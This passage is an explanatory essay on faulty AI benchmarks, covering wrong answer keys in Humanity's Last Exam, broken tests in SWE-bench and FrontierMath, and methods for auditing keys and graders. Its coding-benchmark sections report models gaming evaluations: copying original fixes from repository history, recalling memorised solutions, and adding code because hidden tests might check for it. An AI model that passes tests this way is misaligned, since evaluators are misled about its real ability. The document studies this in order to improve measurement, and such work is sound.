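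Filtering questions with more models can raise or lower the share of faulty ones, depending on the rule. If two models are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors, 84% of the questions kept are faulty when both models must fail, compared with 22% when only one has to. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the two rules will differ less than this, but requiring both to fail always leaves fewer sound questions for the same number of faulty ones.

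### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a strict rule for selecting hard questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in over a hundred subjects. The submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. Every model had to fail a question with a short exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

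Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. These rewards attracted experts, but a question qualified only if the models failed it, and this automatic test could not separate hard questions from faulty ones. Someone who kept adjusting a question until the models failed could easily end up with an ambiguous one.

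The system logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed the test and went to human reviewers. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, reports that 3,000 questions remained at the first public release. The makers later cut the set to 2,500. The filter saved reviewers from checking the other 57,000 attempts, which would have taken 4,750 hours at five minutes each. It could also have concentrated errors. If 3% of all attempts had faulty answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of what the reviewers received.

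The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. Each question got one to three reviews, and then organisers and selected reviewers chose the best questions in a second round. But reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, which may be enough time to see whether a graduate-level question is clear, but often not whether its answer is right. After the release, the makers paid people to report errors, hired students to solve a sample of the questions in full, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer.

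### How many of the answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions using one of its agents and independent experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Ríos traces the high error rate to how the exam's makers selected questions.

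The makers then reported their own audits in a revised paper. They had experts check two samples of 300 questions, let the question writers respond to objections, and removed or revised similar questions between rounds. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. For a sample of 300, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 20%. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, they found about 18% disagreement.

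Phan and colleagues attribute the gap between 18% and 29% mainly to the number of reviewers. When they counted a question as disputed if a single expert objected, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. They consider their disagreement rate normal for expert-level tests.

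The first argument is convincing, because an objection from one expert does not prove an error. The second is less helpful to anyone collecting a model's mistakes. If only the person who ran an experiment can confirm the answer, nobody else can show that a model got it wrong. Giving question writers a right of reply also has a drawback, because they know their questions best but have an interest in defending them. Even the lowest of these figures, 15.4%, is high enough to matter, since it would mean 385 disputed questions out of 2,500.

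### Repairing the set

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the questions as well as count the errors. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then decided which questions were sound and accepted 668 without changes.

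For the questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently wrote corrections that kept each question's original purpose. Models generated further corrections and checked for consistency, and in-house experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are "uncertain", often because checking them requires expertise the team lacked. Many of the revisions change only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, so more than 668 of the 2,500 original answers were right.

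One of the faulty questions is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes tokens, and the target model accepts each with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

The question is what share of tokens the target model should accept if both models are the same. The two probabilities are then equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware rounding differences would make the probabilities slightly different. A model that gave the correct theoretical answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

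The table shows how the repairs changed some of the scores, in per cent, on questions without images. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
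| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The ranking stayed the same, but some of the gaps shrank. For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, which implies that the team changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions. Some of these changes only fixed formatting that distorted the meaning.

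On the unchanged questions, GPT-5.2 must have scored about 40%, so it did better on the repaired questions than on the rest. One would expect this from adversarial filtering, which keeps sound questions only if they are hard but can also keep faulty questions that are easy once repaired. Another possible explanation is that the experts could see the models' answers while making corrections, so some of the new keys may favour the answers models tend to give, although Zhai and colleagues treated those answers only as supporting evidence. They work at Alibaba, which makes one of the tested models, Qwen3-Max, but that model's gain of 8.2 points was no larger than most.

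The wrong keys also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Phan and colleagues had asked each model to state its confidence, and took high confidence in many wrong answers as a sign of hallucination. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions, so some of its confident "mistakes" had been correct answers.

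### Scores rise towards the noise

When the benchmark was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 64.7%, according to figures Agarwal and Jain collected. If the disputed 15.4% of answers are all wrong, a model that is always right would score about 85%. Wrong keys could then explain up to 44% of Opus 5's failures, compared with at most 17% of o1's. The same questions, with the same keys, have therefore become a less reliable way to find models' real mistakes.

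The makers now maintain HLE-Rolling, an updated version for when models reach what Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* calls the original's "noise ceiling". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original exam as a legacy evaluation by October 2026. The company's main index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions.

### When the filter is unfair to one model

Even if every key is right, choosing questions that one model fails can distort a comparison. Suppose models A, B and C each solve 800 of 1,000 sound questions, and the designer keeps the 200 that A fails. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B solves 160 of the 200 and scores 80%. C comes from the same developer as A and fails 120 of the 200, so it scores 40%. A scores zero, although all three models did equally well on the full set.

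In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) filtered older language tests with 18 models. Stronger filter models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended on which model did the filtering. The filter also disproportionately kept questions that annotators disagreed on, as expected from the arithmetic above. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarially built tests ensure low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that the tests should measure.

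Humanity's Last Exam shows little sign of this unfairness, perhaps because its filter combined models from three developers. Grok 2, which was not in the filter, scored 3.0%, about the same as the filter models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3-mini, also outside the filter, scored 13.4% on the questions without images, compared with 7.8% for o1. That gap could be due to the filter or to o3-mini's skill at mathematics, where it did far better than o1.

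The filter models scored above zero because their answers vary between runs. A model may fail a question once even if it usually solves it. Phan and colleagues kept such questions and warned that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

### Removing only the easiest questions

A gentler filter removes only the questions that every model solves. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025) applied such a filter to three existing multiple-choice tests in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*. They ran seven open models from different developers and called a question easy if all seven answered it correctly with confidence above 0.8. They removed 90% of the easy questions and kept a random 10%, partly to check that future models can still answer them.

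The method also removes questions that all seven models answer correctly when shown only the options, since this is a sign of contamination. Finally, it removes half of each group of very similar questions. Together these steps cut MMLU from 14,042 questions to 8,000, and ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, from 3,530 to 1,097. The rankings of 29 models barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.98.

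Scores fell because the easy questions were gone. Qwen2-72B, for example, dropped from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU. Removing questions that every model solves lowers all the scores, but the models make no new mistakes and are no easier to tell apart. The drop therefore doesn't support Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that MMLU may not be saturated yet. The benefit of the shorter test is that it costs less to run.

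SMART filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong keys, though less than the strict rule does. If it removed none of these questions, their share would rise 1.8-fold on MMLU and 3.2-fold on ARC. Gupta and colleagues tried to find and remove wrong keys automatically but did not get satisfactory results, and they warn that the share of errors may rise.

### Filtering kinds of question

A designer can also look for a pattern in a model's failures and write new questions that fit it. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with 189 questions that GPT-4 had failed and asked it to describe what the questions had in common. GPT-4 proposed 14 patterns, and the team had it write 40 new questions for each. People judged its answers, and GPT-4 used their comments to refine the patterns. The team dropped any pattern if GPT-4 consistently answered more than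 half of its questions well.

Eight patterns remained, including complex counting, text manipulation, and questions based on false assumptions. One question gives a sentence about the baseball player Joey Votto and asks how many of its words have "e" as their third letter and end in "n". Anyone can check that the answer is zero by reading the sentence, since "Joey" is the only word with "e" as its third letter, and it ends in "y". GPT-4 then wrote 2,400 questions, and the team removed 565 that did not fit their pattern or had no definite answer. Annotators wrote the answers to the other 1,835, with some help from GPT-4.

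GPT-4 answered 45% of these questions correctly. The team kept the ones GPT-4 got right, so a wrong key did not make a question more likely to be included. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 24% and Llama 3 70B scored 23%, so the choice of patterns did not visibly put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. The comparison is rough, because people marked GPT-4's answers and GPT-4 marked the other models' answers.

Those models are now old, but researchers are still looking for simple failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in groups of four, each built around a task that people find easy and would be surprised to see a frontier model fail. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed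 consistently across repeated attempts and all four prompts in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Most of the remaining errors were in reading images.

If a model answers 97% of sound questions correctly, wrong keys for even 1% of all questions would account for a quarter of its apparent failures, but people can check these keys quickly. Comparing repeated attempts also reveals some mistakes without a key. If a model's answer is three mugs on one attempt and four on another, at least one answer is wrong.

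### A safer procedure

A designer can combine these methods to save work without relying on the filter to judge which keys are correct. Suppose the designer runs three models from different developers on the same 1,000 drafts, 50 of which have faulty keys, and all three models solve 800 of the questions. The designer keeps the other 200 and a random 80 of the 800.

The designer can use the 80 solved questions to check whether later models still get easy questions right, to look for wrong keys that match a misconception the models share, and to estimate a score for the original pool. In that estimate, each of the 80 counts ten times as much as one of the other 200, because it represents ten questions that all the models solved.

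Next, two people who know the subject answer each of the 280 questions without seeing the key or the models' answers. This is a stronger check than asking whether the writer's solution looks reasonable, because a plausible solution can persuade a reviewer who would have reached a different answer alone. If either person disagrees with the key, a third expert reads all the answers and the reasoning behind them, then decides whether to correct or remove the question. At 30 minutes per answer, the first two people need 280 hours in total, compared with 1,000 hours if they answered every draft.

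Suppose the check leads the designer to remove 45 of the 50 faulty questions, along with 10 questions that are sound but unclear. The designer should publish the number removed at each stage, as in the first three columns of this table.

| Stage | Removed | Left | Faulty questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | – | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Remove most of the questions that all models solve | 720 | 280 | 50 (18%) |
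| Answer without seeing the key | 55 | 225 | 5 (2%) |

In a real project, nobody knows the values in the last column, but another expert can estimate the final share of faulty questions by solving a random sample of the finished set. If the expert finds no faults in 50 questions, the share is probably below 6%. The designer should also run the filter models again before publishing their scores, and mark them as filter models in any ranking.

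This procedure depends on the models failing a reasonable number of sound questions. If the best model solves 99% of these, a check that finds 90% of the faulty keys still leaves five questions with faulty keys for every nine or ten sound ones that the model fails. In that case, the designer would do better to return to the pilot stage and look for a harder kind of task.

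## How to check the answer key and the grader

When a model scores 95%, the other 5% may be its own mistakes, faults in the answer key, or good answers that the grader rejected. The score is the same in each case, so someone has to go through the failed items to find the cause. Researchers who did this in 2025 and 2026 found that the tests were at fault in a large share of cases. They also found items that models had passed but should have failed.

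### Why the last few per cent are the least reliable

A grader can reject right responses and accept wrong ones. Suppose it rejects a share $\beta$ of the right responses and accepts a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. A model that really solves a share $s$ of the tasks will then score

$$s(1-\beta) + (1-s)\alpha$$

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers ($\beta$) and accepts 5% of wrong ones ($\alpha$). A perfect model then scores 90%. A model that solves 95% of the tasks scores 85.8%, and two-thirds of its recorded failures are correct answers. As with human checkers, correct answers marked wrong make up a larger share of the recorded failures as models improve.

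Running the model again doesn't help much in finding faulty items. A faulty answer key or grader tends to mark the same good answer wrong every time, so the model appears to fail the item consistently.

### Fifteen old tests, cleaned

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether the remaining failures on saturated benchmarks were real model errors. They took fifteen older benchmarks, or random parts of them, and had several frontier models answer every question. A person inspected each question that at least one model had failed. The team corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the results "platinum benchmarks", meaning tests on which a model can score 100%.

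One GSM8K problem gives the number of stalls as ten in its first sentence and twenty in its second. The reading test SQuAD2.0 includes the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker changed "is" to "isn't" in an older question to make it unanswerable from the passage.

The table gives results for seven of the tests. The last two columns are averages over the models.

| Test | Questions checked | Removed | Key corrected | Errors per model, before | Errors per model, after |
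|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
| HotpotQA (questions about several texts) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

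The team removed or corrected 27 of the GSM8K questions (9%), although GSM8K's makers had estimated that fewer than 2% had serious faults. The average model made only about five fewer errors after the cleaning, so it must have already given the answer in the key on most of those 27 questions. A model can do this on an ambiguous question if it reads the question as the writer did. Having 9% faulty questions therefore doesn't limit a model's score to 91%.

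On the Winograd and high-school mathematics questions, nearly all the errors were the models' mistakes rather than faults in the benchmark. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. In another, 4,422 students travel in buses with six seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then added a bus because there can't be a fraction of one, although 737 is already a whole number. On similar problems that the team generated with prime-number answers, Claude made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time.

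Anyone can confirm mistakes like these, but in the uncleaned tests they were hidden among faulty questions. They were also already becoming rare. GPT-4o's August 2024 version made 73 errors on the 3,000 cleaned questions, and o1 at its highest setting made 23, with none on ten of the fifteen tests. The published results end in January 2025, so they don't show how many errors the 2026 models would make. Even a perfect score on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions would only show that a model probably fails less than about 1.1% of such problems.

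The cleaned tests still contain faults, because nobody inspected the questions that every model had passed. An expert working on *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* later found 16 more faulty GSM8K questions. Some of these may be faults in the grading program, a type of fault that Vendrow and colleagues did not count.

### When software tests do the grading

Many coding benchmarks use software tests, short programs that run the model's code and check what it does. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. Its revised code must pass hidden tests that the original code fails, and other tests to check that nothing else has broken.

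The programmer who made the original repair usually wrote the hidden tests, and wrote them to check one particular solution. To try to deal with this, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still put the error rate in this set at 5% to 10%.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

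In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original solution that a good solution doesn't need. In one task, the model has to make a diagram-drawing tool recognise type hints, the notes in Python code that show what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the bug report. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests run.

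In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad because they checked for things the task description didn't ask for. In one, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three. The task description mentions only one, so a model that fixes only that one will fail. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 did not solve them reliably. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%, still well above Epoch AI's estimate. Each task had already passed a review by three engineers. Because OpenAI did not check the tasks that o3 solved reliably, the audit provides little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass.

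### Passing a test that should be impossible

A model can pass a test that is too narrow if it remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, a Django task, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django introduced the parameter in about version 4.1, and added it because hidden tests might check for it.

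OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and solution from its ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for a task after seeing a short piece of the description. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

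These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. They don't show how much this raised any score, because OpenAI published selected cases and not the share of tasks each model remembered. Narrow tests and leaked solutions are worse together than either is alone, because a model that remembers the solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

Later scores fit that explanation. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June. It failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty. Either it had memorized or guessed details missing from the descriptions, or a good model could infer more from the surrounding code than the engineers had thought.

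### The recommended replacement

In the same announcement, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. The next day, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it. Claude did much of the analysis. Many of the tests were too lenient. For example, one task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a program that still requires one would pass.

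In another task, code passes the tests only if it contains a bug. The software has a rule called "is not one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return "true", but the test passes only if it returns "false". The project's programmers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark uses the original tests.

OpenAI did its own audit that summer, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming an opinion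 before they saw any of the models' analysis.

The agents counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers were much more likely to report tests that let incomplete work through. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

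Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same close review, so the true figure may be higher. OpenAI sells models that compete on this test, but its findings are more believable because outsiders reached similar ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, though Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark.

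A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, which an audit limited to failures would miss.

### What turns up among the passes

Models passed some SWE-bench Pro tasks by copying the original fix. The project folders they worked in could include the record of later changes, which contained that fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied solutions from this record.

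The makers of the coding tool Cursor read transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to see how often it retrieved a public fix instead of solving the problem. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports that it did so in 63% of its successes. When Cursor deleted the record and cut off internet access, the model's score fell by 14 points.

If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks it looked up, its score would have fallen by 63%, or 44 points from a score of 70%. It lost far less, so it could solve most of those tasks by itself but looked them up when it could. The original passes are poor evidence that the model has the skill, but they don't show that it lacks it.

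### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, uses definite answers rather than software tests. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts reviewed them. Still, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), early checks by people suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

In May 2026, Epoch AI was partway through a new AI-assisted review of its FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them and that most of the flags were probably right. People then reviewed the problems thoroughly, and Epoch AI released the new version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

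A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so reviewers can easily overlook a missing condition. A capable model can attempt every problem many times. If its attempts repeatedly produce the same answer and that answer differs from the key, there is reason to check both the problem and the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one such case in the public sample, where the printed problem contained a mistake and several models had correctly solved it as printed.

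Scores rose across the board after the corrections, and the ranking of models stayed much the same, as you would expect if most of the errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong and had affected all the leading models similarly. But corrections can also change the ranking. On GSM8K, where the leading models' scores are very close, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last to second after a revision.

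The size of the increase on FrontierMath is harder to interpret. Digital Applied lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the corrections. Excluding the two public problems, those scores are roughly 17 of 48 and 30 of 41. But Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in that tier. For the corrections alone to bring it close to 30, GPT-5.5 would have had to fail all 12 before, solve all 12 afterwards, and have solved none of the seven problems that Epoch AI removed. Different test settings or luck more likely contributed too.

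### Flagging items by who passes them

An auditor with thousands of items needs a way to decide which to read first. One way is to start with those that weak models get right and strong models get wrong.

Suppose six models have overall scores of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and only those with 60, 80 and 90 answer a certain true-or-false question correctly. The correlation between getting this question right and the overall score is 0.68. If the key has the wrong answer to the question, every model's mark on it is reversed, and the correlation becomes −0.68.

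*Fantastic Bugs* gives the reasoning behind this check. Let $X_j$ be 1 if a model gets item $j$ right and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_j(\theta)$ be the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ gets it right. If one general ability explains the results, and models of equal ability succeed or fail on different items independently, then for any two items

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(p_j(\theta),\, p_k(\theta)\big) \ge 0$$

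If the chance of answering each item correctly rises with ability, the covariance between two items can't be negative. An item that tends to correlate negatively with the others breaks this assumption, and a faulty answer key is one possible reason.

The researchers applied this to nine benchmarks and gave experts the 50 most suspicious items from each. On the benchmark where it worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. For comparison, the cleaned version of GSM8K marks 88 of 997 questions as faulty, so 50 random questions would contain four or five faulty ones.

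Some of the faults would be hard to find by reading the questions alone. A Thai exam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but scanning software probably misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, so none of the options was right. In a safety test, a prompt in slang asks for a story about a scheming businesswoman and calls her a "bird". Models that missed the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and got better marks.

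For this method, the researchers recommend results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which a new benchmark won't have. The method also can't flag an item that every model fails, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. On a hard test, many of the items with wrong keys will be like this. The method can also flag a sound item if it needs a different skill from the rest of the test. For example, a Thai company's model might know more Thai idioms than a stronger American one.

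### Carrying out an audit

The easiest check is to run the official solution through its own grader. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) did this for Datacurve's benchmark. If the official solution fails, the item is broken. The auditor can also submit an empty or deliberately wrong solution, and if it passes, the grader is too lenient. For short answers, the auditor can submit the right answer in several forms to see whether the grader accepts them all. The program that marked GSM8K for one public leaderboard accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

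The auditor should then closely examine every item that the best models fail in most of several attempts, every item with a suspicious correlation, and a random sample of the rest.

A model can do the first check of each question. It receives the question, the key, some responses and, for code, a runnable copy of the project. It should say what is wrong and give evidence that a person can check, such as a calculation, a source or a working program that the tests reject. In *Fantastic Bugs*, o1 checked the first 100 GSM8K questions in this way, and 98% of its flags were right. About 30 of the questions had a fault, and in 28 of those the fault was in the grading program.

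People make the decision, and they should write down their own view of the item before reading the model's. They should also record whether the fault is in the question, the key or the grader, since this determines how much work the repair takes. If they change the key or the grader, a program can regrade the saved responses, but if they change the question, every model has to answer it again.

Finally, someone has to check a random sample of passes for each model. Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer reads 60 of the 900 passing responses and finds that three are wrong. At that 5% rate, the passes would include about 45 mistakes, in addition to the 100 recorded failures. With a sample of 60, the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 125, so a lenient grader could have missed more mistakes than it caught. For coding tasks, the reviewer should read the transcript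 as well as the finished code, because copied code looks just like original code.

### Does this bend the test towards the models?

If models help correct a benchmark's answer key, the key may drift towards the answers models tend to give. Scores would then rise, and some real mistakes would no longer be counted.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, and the answer key is wrong on 50. On five of those 50, the model makes the same mistake as the key, so the grader marks it right. On the other 45, the model is right but the grader marks it wrong. The grader records 80 failures, 35 of them real, and the model scores 92%.

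An error-free audit of the failures would correct the 45 wrong keys and leave 35 failures. Suppose instead that the reviewers are sometimes too easily persuaded and accept the model's wrong answer in seven of those 35 cases, leaving 28 failures. The score is then 97.2% when it should be 96%. The difference looks small, but 12 of the model's 40 mistakes are missing, which is a serious loss for anyone who wants to study them. Even an error-free audit of the failures would have missed five of the 12, because they were marked as passes.

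In the 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers who judged the tasks before reading the models' analysis found more faults than the agents did, so they were not merely approving the agents' findings. In the FrontierMath audit, the ranking hardly moved, so the corrections probably did not favour one developer. But a stable ranking can't rule out a bias that favours all models equally, which a mistake shared by many models would produce.

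People also make mistakes when checking answers. Vendrow and colleagues compared their cleaned mathematics questions with another team's manual revision of MMLU. The two versions agreed on 99 of 100 questions, and on the remaining one, an expert from the other team had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Two-fifths of FrontierMath's problems would also still have errors if models had not been used to check them.

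The auditor can measure the reviewers' bias by mixing 20 false objections in with the real ones. In each false objection, a model argues persuasively against a key that is known to be right. If the reviewers accept four of the 20, they are probably also excusing about a fifth of the model's real mistakes, and they should demand stronger evidence before anyone changes a key.

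## How to keep a task set useful after release

A task set can lose its value after release because its items end up in models' training data or because models become good at the skill it measures. Most of a maintainer's options help with only one of these problems.

| Choice | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark or encrypt the public files | Accidental training on the items | Very little, but it depends on developers' cooperation |
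| Keep the items private | Accidental and most deliberate training on the items | Outsiders can't check the answer key |
| Use only questions newer than a model's training data | Training on the items | A steady supply of new questions |
| Replace items on a schedule | Training on the items | Writing and checking new items, and running models on them |
| Release a harder level | Models that have mastered the old level | A new design and often a new human baseline |

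### Marked and encrypted files

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in all its files so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. The idea began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, according to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*. *BetterBench* (2024) mentions a second use, finding out who trained on the test. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen a document that contained it, but that document may have been a discussion of the benchmark with none of its questions.

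*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same canary string in its public code and on every private item to detect leaks. It treats the private items as leaked if a model reproduces the string and the model's developer never had access to the public code. But outsiders can rarely know what a developer's web crawler collected. If a model reproduced a string that appears only on the private items, that would be better evidence of a leak.

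Encryption can keep a test out of crawled training data even if the developer has never heard of the benchmark, while a canary string fails if the developer ignores it. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends putting the test in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. Anyone can open the file, but a crawler that collects plain text gets nothing useful. The paper also recommends a licence that forbids redistributing the test unencrypted. Neither measure stops deliberate training on the test. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) therefore argues that developers who publish scores on public tests should release their training data or report how much of the test it contained.

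### What privacy protects against

Keeping a test offline stops crawlers from collecting it, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model through another company, Fireworks. This works only when a developer lets others host its model. Otherwise, the maintainer has to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

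A funder may also have access to the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some of the problems, and it links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Such a disclosure should state who paid, who can see the questions and the solutions, and how many items nobody outside the team has seen. Readers can then compare scores on the seen and unseen items. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once in two runs, and that five of those eight were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Payments for individual tests matter too. Epoch AI states that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, which scored 2% on Tier 4, and that it would have published the results whatever they were.

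Keeping problems private also makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and outsiders could have checked only the 12 public ones. A maintainer can reduce this risk by showing the private problems to independent experts who agree to keep them secret.

A private test still saturates when models learn the skill it tests, as happened with FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC Prize's hidden games. Privacy may delay saturation, but the study of 60 benchmarks included too few private tests to show whether it does.

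### LiveBench

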